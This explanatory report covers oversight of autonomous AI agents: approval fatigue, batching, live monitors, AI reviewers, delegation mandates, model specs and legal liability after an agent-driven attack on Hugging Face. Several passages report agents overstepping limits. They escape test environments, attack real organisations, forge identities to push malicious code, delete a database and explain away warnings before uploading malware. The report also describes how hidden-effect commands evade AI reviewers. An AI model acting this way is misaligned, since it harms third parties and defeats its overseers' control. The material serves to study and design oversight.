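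A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and in 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports of damaged files, the user had approved everything automatically. A sandbox that blocks too much legitimate work can therefore leave people less safe if they respond by turning it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

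### Reviewing in batches

An agent can collect the actions that need approval and present them together, as YoloFS does with file changes. Reviewing 400 actions in ten batches, at five minutes per batch, takes 50 minutes and interrupts the reviewer ten times instead of 400. Batching can also make some problems easier to notice, such as a duplicate in a list of a month's payments.

How the batch presents the actions may matter. Hossain and colleagues compared a complete chronological log with a screen that contained the same facts but stated the combined effect of the steps, for example that an attachment contained raw invoice rows. Participants approved 32.5% of unsafe requests with the log and 24.2% with the combined statement, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The combined statement didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps,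 as each group approved seven of 30 such requests.

Large batches are hard to review. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues had difficulty with large changes or changes across many files. If the first action in a batch is a mistake, the agent may build the rest on it before anyone checks. Batches also suit only actions that can wait, so they don't work for urgent repairs.

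### Watching and interrupting

A person can also watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, as 57% of the developers in the same survey said they did. This works well when a mistake unfolds slowly, such as when an agent spends an hour building the wrong feature. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in one call, which no one watching could have interrupted.

For fast mistakes, an automated monitor has to hold each action until it has checked it. Anthropic built one for its security tests after the incidents in which its models attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that if a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. (If the run has subagents, ending it means stopping the whole tree.)

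Before that, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of records afterwards. If such a review covers 5% of the records, it has a 95% chance of missing any particular bad run. When it finds one, the harm has already happened. Reviewing afterwards is still useful for finding patterns and fixing their causes, but it can't replace a monitor that can stop a run.

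For monitoring to work, people also have to believe its warnings. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer.

### A second AI as reviewer

A harness can send approval requests to another AI model instead of a person, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes for Codex. When an action would take the agent outside its sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides whether the action may run and gives a reason. If the reviewer refuses, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests. The agent found an alternative in four of those cases and asked a person in three.

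Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the agent that acts separate from the reviewer, because an agent trying to finish its task has an incentive to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. A reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published error rates. Those for Claude Code's auto mode in real use come from Anthropic by way of Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*:

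| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Real use | 17% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Commands planted in the 1,053-person study | 11% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic cases of hidden malicious instructions | 0.7% |

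These figures come from different tests, so they can't show which product is better. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results. But in the 1,053-person study, people and the AI reviewer judged the same commands. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring a person's approval as well as the AI's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

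The other drawback is false alarms. In real use, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous, then at the published rates the reviewer would stop 83 of them and about 400 harmless ones. A person who received all these alarms would see nearly five false ones for each real one, and might start dismissing them. That is a good reason to let the agent look for another route before asking a person, as both products do. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

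The AI reviewer can be much less effective when the text of a command hides its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent model ran without any approval step.

Their own system, Caper, gives the reviewer more to go on:

1. It takes a snapshot and runs the command in an isolated container with no network access.
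2. It records which files the command and any programs it started read or changed, and which connections they attempted.
3. It condenses this into a report of typically about one kilobyte, and an AI reviewer compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm. Each dangerous task was paired with a harmless one that used the same command but a harmless tool. A reviewer without the report blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous ones. With the report, it blocked 1%. This is strong evidence that seeing a command's effects helps, even though the researchers designed the tasks and ran each one only once. The report added little to the cost, and each decision took about three seconds, so reviewing 400 commands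 would add about 20 minutes of waiting and need no human attention.

YoloFS, which shows the agent its own changes and lets it undo them, left damage in 35.3% of these tasks. The agent often saw the damage and accepted it, so an independent judge seems to add protection beyond making changes visible.

Caper can't test an action whose whole purpose is to affect the outside world. It can detect that a command tries to send an email, but it can't predict what the recipient will do with it. A malicious program could also run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later.

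How much protection an AI reviewer adds depends on the agent it reviews. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack agents with malicious instructions hidden in websites and other content. Against Anthropic's newest models, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% with one.

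An AI reviewer also has to guess what the user wants. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can settle some requests, because only the user has the necessary information. If someone asks an agent to delete old photos, a reviewer can check how old the photos are but not which ones the user would miss. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the scope or risk unclear, and according to Yan, it failed to stop some actions that needed approval. This gives good reason to ask users what they want, but little reason to ask them whether a shell command is safe.

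### What a monitor has to see

A monitor that reads only the agent's messages and tool calls would have missed dev112's overspending, which came from a separate script. To catch such a case, a monitor needs to track every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and record its network connections. It also needs usage figures from each provider, because a connection to OpenAI looks much the same whether it costs five cents or $50.

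Records of what an agent's actions changed should come from the computer, not the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files were used to make others, so it would record that report.csv contains raw invoice rows whatever the agent calls it. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the monitor can't trace where a file came from, it reports the origin as unknown instead of treating the file as safe.

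A useful monitor for a long run would combine several records:

| What it watches | What it can catch | What it can miss on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's written reasoning | A stated plan to get around a limit | Intentions the agent doesn't write down |
| Tool calls | An openly destructive command | What a script does once it is running |
| Files, programs and connections | Hidden deletions and unexpected uploads | Changes on another company's servers |
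| Bills and usage at each provider | Spending by any program with the key | Damage that costs nothing |

The agent must not be able to change these records or switch the monitor off. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Detailed monitoring reduces employees' privacy, because a record of every file and connection on a work computer includes their activity as well as the agent's. Running the agent in its own container or account keeps much of the employee's activity out of the record.

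### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as people give agents more control. They oppose building agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people, and favour systems in which people keep some control.

The experiments on approval don't refute this argument, because people can keep control without approving every step. A person who sets the boundary and can stop the run has real control over an agent that makes thousands of decisions alone. The Navier–Stokes agents worked in isolation, and researchers could move or stop them, so even that run wasn't fully autonomous in this sense. But the argument assumes that human control prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. That assumption looks doubtful if control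 consists of clicking "approve", since the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands.

The alternative is to widen an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable, much as companies do with new staff. This captures more of the benefits of delegation. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees, but wrote in April 2026 that agents did not yet deserve them.

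It depends on having an honest record of reliability, and a history of approvals isn't one. Suppose that an agent has made 500 requests, five of them dangerous, and that its principal notices 13.6% of dangerous requests. The chance that the principal noticed none of the five is

$$(1 - 0.136)^{5} \approx 0.48.$$

So the agent would look perfectly safe about half the time. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Planting a few harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse would show how reliable the approval record is.

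The record must also come from similar work. Editing 10,000 documents without trouble is little evidence of how an agent would handle a bank account, and an update to the model can suddenly change the agent's behaviour. If snapshots can restore the work, a principal can widen permissions early and learn from mistakes with little loss. Mistakes in payments, publication and deletions on other companies' servers may be permanent, so Mitchell and colleagues' caution matters more there. Anthropic, which made auto mode the default, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

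## What should the principal settle before the run starts?

A principal who won't approve each step has to make the important decisions before the run and write them down. These decisions form a mandate, which states what the agent may do and spend during the run, and when it must ask or stop. dev112's brief was partly a mandate, but it set no budget for services dev112 hadn't thought of.

### The parts of a mandate

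A mandate starts with the reason for the task. An agent told only to compare 40 suppliers may study all of them equally. If it also knows that the company needs the goods before Christmas, it can drop the suppliers that deliver in January.

The principal should next settle which resources the agent may use, such as data, tools and machines. Zeltser, in *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, where "writing" means changes that the agent can undo by itself. The principal decides how independently the agent may act in each class. An agent might read mailboxes freely but need approval for every message it deletes. Sorting actions this way can also reduce the number of approvals. For example, a principal can let an agent disable unused firewall rules without approval and require approval only for deleting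 them.

The budget should be a single total that includes rented computers and subagents, because an agent can stay within a token budget and still overspend on computers. The mandate also limits how many subagents the run may create and how many layers they may form.

The principal should set rules for when to stop a single line of work and when to stop the whole run. The principal should also tell the agent in these rules that a report of failure is an acceptable result, because Anthropic's research model gave up on an impossible task much more readily when its instructions allowed it to.

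Some actions always need a person's decision, however confident the agent is. These are the reserved actions.

An expiry date ends the agent's authority even if everyone has forgotten about the run. Under Zeltser's scheme, once the grant expires, the agent needs approval for its actions until the accountable person renews it. This is less strict than stopping the agent outright, but it has the same effect when nobody is available to give approval, such as in the middle of the night.

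Finally, the principal should name in the mandate someone the agent can ask, a deputy for that person, and a person who can undo a wrong action. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) proposes budgeting people's attention alongside cost and reliability. A mandate could, for example, limit the agent to ten questions per run, which would encourage it to combine small ones.

### What the list leaves out

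No list of permissions or prohibitions can be complete, because the principal writes it before knowing what the agent will come across. If dev112 had prohibited the metered service too, the agent might have found a third way to spend money. So the mandate needs a default for actions it doesn't mention.

Allowing everything unlisted would have permitted dev112's bill. Prohibiting everything unlisted is safer, but the agent would then have to ask before creating a temporary folder, and people who receive 40 trivial questions stop reading them. A workable default depends on what the action could cost:

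- The agent may take an unlisted action if it affects only the run's own files, is easy to undo and fits the budget.
- Otherwise the agent has to ask.
- If nobody answers, the agent leaves the action undone, records it and continues with other work.

Under this default, the Codex session would have had to ask before using the metered service, and Grigorev's agent before running the "destroy" command. The harness should define "the run's own files" by location, because an agent can mistake a shared folder for its own, much as Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of an exercise.

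The purpose should also limit the permissions the mandate grants. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from OpenAI's current rules for its models, in which a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the model should still stop, because fraudsters posing as suppliers often begin by requesting such a change.

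### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026) formalise this kind of arrangement in *Toward a Science of Intent*. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks at its edge. Outside it, the agent either escalates the decision to a person or abstains.

An action $a$ is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions:

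- $\sigma(a)$: it serves the task that the principal meant.
- $\varepsilon(a)$: it relies on acceptable evidence, such as current prices.
- $\pi(a)$: it follows a permitted method.
- $\iota(a)$: the agent has the authority to take it.

If $A$ is the set of available actions and $\land$ means "and", the envelope is

$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \varepsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}.$$

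In words, the envelope contains every available action that meets all four conditions.

Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may hold a new fare and draft a message without asking if the flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive. It has to use airline data less than 15 minutes old. It asks if the extra cost is close to $200, and it can't change an international trip without approval. Because the formula has an exact cutoff, the principal has to decide what counts as close, for example $180 to $200.

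An agent often can't be certain that an action meets the conditions. Armesto and Kolb therefore also define a version with probabilities:

$$D^{\alpha} = \{a \in A : \Pr[\sigma(a) \land \varepsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)] \ge \alpha(R(a))\}.$$

Here $R(a)$ is the severity of the action and $\alpha$ is the confidence the agent needs, which never falls as severity rises. If the four conditions are independent and an agent is 99% sure of each, it is 96% sure that all four hold. That might be enough to reformat a document, but not to delete customer records.

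Actions that the mandate allows individually can still be unacceptable together. For example, a company may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. An agent that checks only its next action would miss this, so the mandate needs rules about sequences and totals.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It also doesn't specify how fast the required confidence should rise, and an agent can't apply the second formula without that rate.

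### When a question is worth its cost

A simple cost comparison can supply the missing numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is a mistake the principal would have prevented, $L$ the loss if so, and $c$ the cost of asking, including any delay. If a good answer always prevents the loss, the agent should ask when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose answering an agent's question takes a person five minutes, worth $5. A 0.5% chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $100, so asking is worthwhile. The same chance of losing $40 is an expected loss of 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

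People don't always give good answers. If the person prevents the loss only a fraction $d$ of the time, the left side becomes $dpL$. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking the first question would still prevent $13.60 of expected loss at a cost of $5.

The rule also gives a value for $\alpha$. An agent may act alone if its confidence that the action is acceptable, $1 - p$, is at least

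$$\alpha(L) = 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

when $L$ is greater than $c$. For a $5 question, this works out as follows:

| Possible loss | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|
| $40 | 87.5% |
| $500 | 99% |
| $2,000 | 99.75% |
| $20,000 | 99.975% |

The cost of asking varies during a run. If the agent asks at 11 p.m. and a $4-an-hour machine sits idle until 8 a.m., the question costs $41 instead of $5. Asking about the $20,000 loss is still worthwhile, but the agent should settle some smaller matters itself. If the agent can do other useful work while it waits, the cost is closer to $5.

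The rule can miss risks that add up if the agent applies it to each step separately. If asking costs $5, an agent facing 100 purchases, each with an expected loss of $4, would never ask, although the total expected loss is $400. One question covering all 100 purchases would be well worth the $5.

### If the agent misjudges the chance

If a mistake would lose $20,000 and asking the principal costs $5, asking is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above 0.025%. If the true chance is 0.5%, an agent that underestimates it tenfold will still ask. But if the agent estimates 0.01%, it will expect to lose only $2 and go ahead, leaving the principal $95 worse off on average than if it had asked.

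Overestimating costs less, since an unnecessary question about the $40 loss wastes $4.80. But a hundred such questions waste $480, and the person may start approving requests without reading them.

An agent's errors may also be biased towards going ahead. An agent that explains away warnings, as Claude Mythos 5 did before uploading its malicious package, will calculate a low $p$ when the danger is greatest.

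A mandate can limit the damage by setting a minimum for the agent's estimate of its chance of error. If the agent has to treat every irreversible step as at least 1% likely to be a mistake, it will ask whenever the possible loss exceeds $500. Reserved actions are a stronger protection because they don't depend on the estimate. Zeltser recommends requiring approval for actions that have wide effects or can't be undone quickly, however sure the AI sounds.

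Checking the agent's estimates against its record takes a lot of data. After 600 similar decisions without a mistake, a principal could be 95% confident only that the chance of a mistake in each decision is below 0.5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.025% would take about 12,000 decisions without a mistake.

The agent can also misjudge the loss, especially when only the principal knows what a file is for. If the agent can't estimate the loss, it should ask the principal or, if a delay would do little harm, wait.

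### What developers ask of their models

A principal's mandate adds to rules that the developer has already tried to teach the model. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 version has a section on the scope of autonomy, under which the model and the user should agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including time and money, and when the model must pause. OpenAI suggests recording this in a form with fields for permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and other constraints.

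Every scope needs a shutdown timer. The agent must not hack, acquire resources or create subagents unless its instructions explicitly authorise that action. Subagents must work within the same scope and obey any later order to stop.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London without mentioning a budget. Before booking anything, the model proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours and asks whether they are right. This is a practical way to get a mandate from someone who would never write one, as long as they read the proposal.

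The 2025 version also tells models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and to make backups or do trial runs before actions that aren't. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the model should offer to archive them instead.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on October 29, 2026, that puts more weight on judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The revision keeps the London example, and according to Clubic, the model must stay within the limits even if exceeding them would benefit the user. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes a new rule that models shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

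OpenAI also changed its rule on side effects from a "root" rule, which users can't override, to a "user-level" rule, which they can override explicitly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the guidance on authorisation and trade-offs is now clearer. Mowshowitz regrets the lower status but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference. The change makes sense for a user's own files, since users should be able to wipe their own disks. It makes less sense for side effects on other people, who haven't agreed to anything, although the remaining root rules protect them to some extent.

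Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons than on fixed rules. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. It should avoid high-stakes actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. In line with the asking rule above, the constitution says that a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

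Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must stay within their authorised scope, use only the access they need and stop working when their authorisation expires. If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Microsoft also asked the public how the code should deal with systems of several agents.

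Both styles are useful in a mandate. A harness can automatically check a $4,000 limit, but not whether the principal "would have prohibited" something. But a test based on what the principal would want can cover a case nobody listed, such as the changed bank details. It therefore makes sense to set numerical limits where possible and rely on the model's judgement for the rest.

### Do models follow these rules?

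OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach the opposite, and training can't cover every situation. A model may also behave well in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in a new situation.

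Alongside that explanation, OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The company concludes that its models have improved, though a small part of the measured gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. That may be right on average, but a few examples can't show that a model follows a particular rule reliably. A model that breaks a rule 10% of the time would still pass all five of five independent tests of it 59% of the time.

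Microsoft hasn't trained its current models on its code for human oversight. It is preparing tests of 15 behaviours, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One scenario checks whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without also undoing the part already completed. The published examples are synthetic conversations, which are weaker evidence than watching an agent handle a real transfer.

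In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, 10 of 122 runs included online actions that nobody had authorised, according to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. In one run, an agent invented identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. The 8% rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off.

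Nine months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published rules against unauthorised hacking and told models to treat side effects as real even in tests. Its agents attacked anyway, and many wrote that the target was out of scope. A principal should therefore repeat the important limits in the mandate and have the harness enforce them, even if the developer has already published the same limits.

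### Purchases while the person is away

When an agent buys something, the seller and the bank also need to know what the principal allowed. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that they need to establish who authorised a payment, what mandate constrained it and how to reconstruct it later. A signed payment mandate can provide much of this information. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, introduced one version of such a mandate.

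If the person is present, they can sign the exact basket and price. If they will be away, they sign the conditions in advance:

1. The principal asks for two concert tickets at no more than $150 each, to buy by Friday. Software turns this into a structured record.
2. The principal's device signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing $150 to $1,500 would make the check fail.
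3. The agent finds tickets at $140 and presents the mandate with the seller's offer.
4. The seller or payment company checks the signature, the price and the date. If everything fits, the payment goes through and both sides keep the record.

The signature shows what the principal authorised, but the agent can still choose badly within those terms. Two seats behind a pillar would satisfy the mandate. Tickets from a fraudulent seller might too, unless the principal had limited the purchase to named shops.

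An agent could also present the same mandate to two sellers. To prevent this, a single payment company has to keep a running total and refuse the second purchase. The company also has to check whether the principal has cancelled the mandate, because cancelling it does not invalidate the signature.

### A mandate for a $2,000 research run

Suppose a food company wants a better program for forecasting its sales. It has 16 possible designs, as in the earlier contest, and each unit of training takes two hours on a $4-an-hour machine, so a unit costs $8. The mandate could read as follows, with invented names:

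| Part | Terms | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find a design with a forecast error at least 5% below the current program's, so that less food spoils. Measure it on data kept out of training. | Principal, who reads the report |
| Resources | A read-only copy of the sales data, one project folder and up to eight machines at $4 an hour. | A separate user account for the run |
| Budget | $2,000 in total: $1,024 for the contest, $192 to finish two dropped designs, $400 for tokens, $184 for repeats and failed jobs, $200 held back for finishing. | Capped accounts that only this run uses |
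| Subagents | One layer, four at a time, 20 in total, $15 of tokens each. Each gets this mandate word for word and only the access its task needs. | Harness |
| Stopping work | Train all 16 designs to 4 units, the best eight to 8 units and the best four to 16. Save every dropped design and the reason. Finish two dropped designs, chosen at random. "No design met the target" is an acceptable result. | Harness saves the designs and makes the random choice |
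| Reserved actions | Ask before sending or publishing anything, buying data, opening an account, using a key not issued for this run or deleting anything the run didn't create. Never end another person's job. | Sandbox and account permissions |
| Anything else | Go ahead if it stays in the project folder, is easy to undo and fits the budget. Otherwise ask. | Agent, within the sandbox |
| Questions | Ask Lena Ortiz, project lead, or Sam Reed, deputy, after two hours. Ask if the expected loss exceeds $5, and treat any irreversible step as at least 1% likely to be a mistake. If neither answers, don't take the action. | Agent; harness blocks reserved actions until someone answers |
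| Expiry | 72 hours after the start. Save all work, stop all subagents and shut down the machines. | Harness, with a separate timer on each machine |

The contest uses 128 units, which cost $1,024. Dropping the first designs after 1 unit would reduce this to $384, but the principal chose to pay $640 more for a fairer first cut. Finishing a dropped design takes at most 12 more units, or $96, so the mandate sets aside $192 for two. With eight machines, the contest takes about 40 hours. The two dropped designs can finish by about hour 48, so the 72-hour limit leaves a day for preparation and delays.

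Suppose the eighth and ninth designs differ by less than two identical runs usually do. The agent can keep both, because training one more design from 4 to 8 units costs $32 and the mandate has $184 for such cases. If it then finds a $50 set of weather data that might improve the forecasts, it has to ask before buying it. If neither Ortiz nor Reed replies, it notes the suggestion in the report and continues without the data. Once spending reaches $1,800, the harness blocks new experiments and leaves the last $200 for saving work, the final test and the report.

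Writing all this might take an hour, worth $60 at the earlier rate, or 3% of the budget. An hour would be too much for a $20 run, but the principal can reuse most of the table and change only the purpose, the amounts and the dates.

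## Who answers for what the agents did?

A mandate sets the agent's limits, but the businesses the agent deals with have usually never seen the mandate. If an agent orders 10,000 kilograms of flour for a restaurant that needs 100, the supplier will expect the restaurant to pay. If the agent breaks into the supplier's computers to look for a better price, the supplier will want compensation. If the agent wastes $5,000 on computing, the restaurant will want its money back from somebody. Different rules decide whether a contract binds the principal, who pays for damage to others, and who bears the principal's own loss.

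### Contracts that nobody read

Lawyers normally use "agent" for a person or company with authority to act for another. An AI model isn't a legal person, so the law on automated contracts treats it as a tool of whoever uses it.

In the United States, the main source of law on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Massachusetts's version of the key provision, *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did, so a principal can't get out of a purchase just by proving they were unaware of it.

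The Act's drafters reasoned that a tool has no will of its own, so the intention behind a contract comes from the people who program and use the tool. They mostly had simple programs in mind, such as one that orders more stock when supplies run low. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

The Act gives some relief for mistakes, mainly those made by people. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated shop's website, and the site offers no chance to correct it, the customer can cancel by promptly reporting the mistake and returning the goods unused. This rule doesn't help if the customer's own agent makes the same mistake. The customer then usually has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is most likely to help if the seller had reason to notice the error.

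The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), deals more directly with unexpected results. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not prevent this. To identify that person, a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The commission adopted the text in July 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it.

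Countries can add an optional article that protects the principal from some surprises. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. For a restaurant that needs 100 kilograms of flour, the article would probably work like this:

| What the agent orders | Could the restaurant have expected it? | Should the supplier have noticed? | Who bears the mistake? |
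|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Yes | No | Restaurant |
| 10,000 kg, from a wholesaler that often gets such orders from new customers | No | No | Restaurant |
| 10,000 kg, from a supplier that has delivered 100 kg a month for years | No | Yes | Supplier |

The first condition is hard to apply to AI agents. Because they are known to be unpredictable, a strict court could decide that a principal should expect almost anything from them. The article would then give principals no protection when they most need it. UNCITRAL's guide mentions a more workable test, under which an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had it known of the action.

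The second condition is harder to apply if the supplier also uses an agent, because no person at the supplier may have seen the order. UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what a party intends or knows when its system acts alone, but left the question to judges. They could sensibly ask what information the supplier's system had, such as the restaurant's past orders.

A seller that has received a signed payment mandate with a $500 limit can hardly claim that a $5,000 order looked normal. But the seller also learns from the mandate how much the buyer is willing to pay.

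Businesses that trade regularly can agree in advance who bears the risk of a surprising order. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for automated contracts between businesses (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). The European Law Institute, which runs the project, has not yet approved them.

### When an agent harms someone else

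A company hacked by an agent usually has no contract with the agent's principal, so to get compensation it typically has to show that somebody's carelessness caused the damage.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, identified no defendant who had won with that argument. Air Canada similarly argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

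The California law therefore changes less than it might seem to. A developer can't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the customer had switched off the safeguards. Two industry groups had objected that the bill might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the final text explicitly allows evidence of all three.

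A well-known test of carelessness comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant was careless if

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the chance of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. This is essentially the rule for when an agent should ask a question, applied to other people's losses. If a $200 sandbox would have prevented a 1% chance of $100,000 in damage, the principal should have used one, because the expected loss was $1,000. Courts rarely have such exact figures. But a mandate and a reliable log can show which risks the principal considered and what they did about them.

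### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that:

1. OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks.
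2. It deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with models.
3. It assured the public that this testing took place under strict control and constant oversight.
4. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
5. It learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

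California concludes that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these incidents are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims.

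OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

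If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But a problem the whole industry knows about is also easier to foresee. The state makes a similar point about OpenAI itself, which had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on how much detail OpenAI had to foresee. Probably nobody predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board. It was much easier to predict that a model being tested for hacking skills might attack something outside the test, and OpenAI's published rules already prohibited unauthorised hacking. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every detail of how it happened. By that standard, the state has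 a good argument, although its unfair competition and nuisance claims have their own requirements. The allegation that OpenAI missed warning signs may matter more, but no court has yet tested the evidence for it.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That may be accurate, but under the 2025 law it would not by itself be a defence if a victim sued for damages in California.

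The state is asking for court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found that both named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. That is very little for OpenAI, and the court orders could matter far more. None of these remedies is designed to cover what the attack cost Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

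Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It relies on the same unfair competition law.

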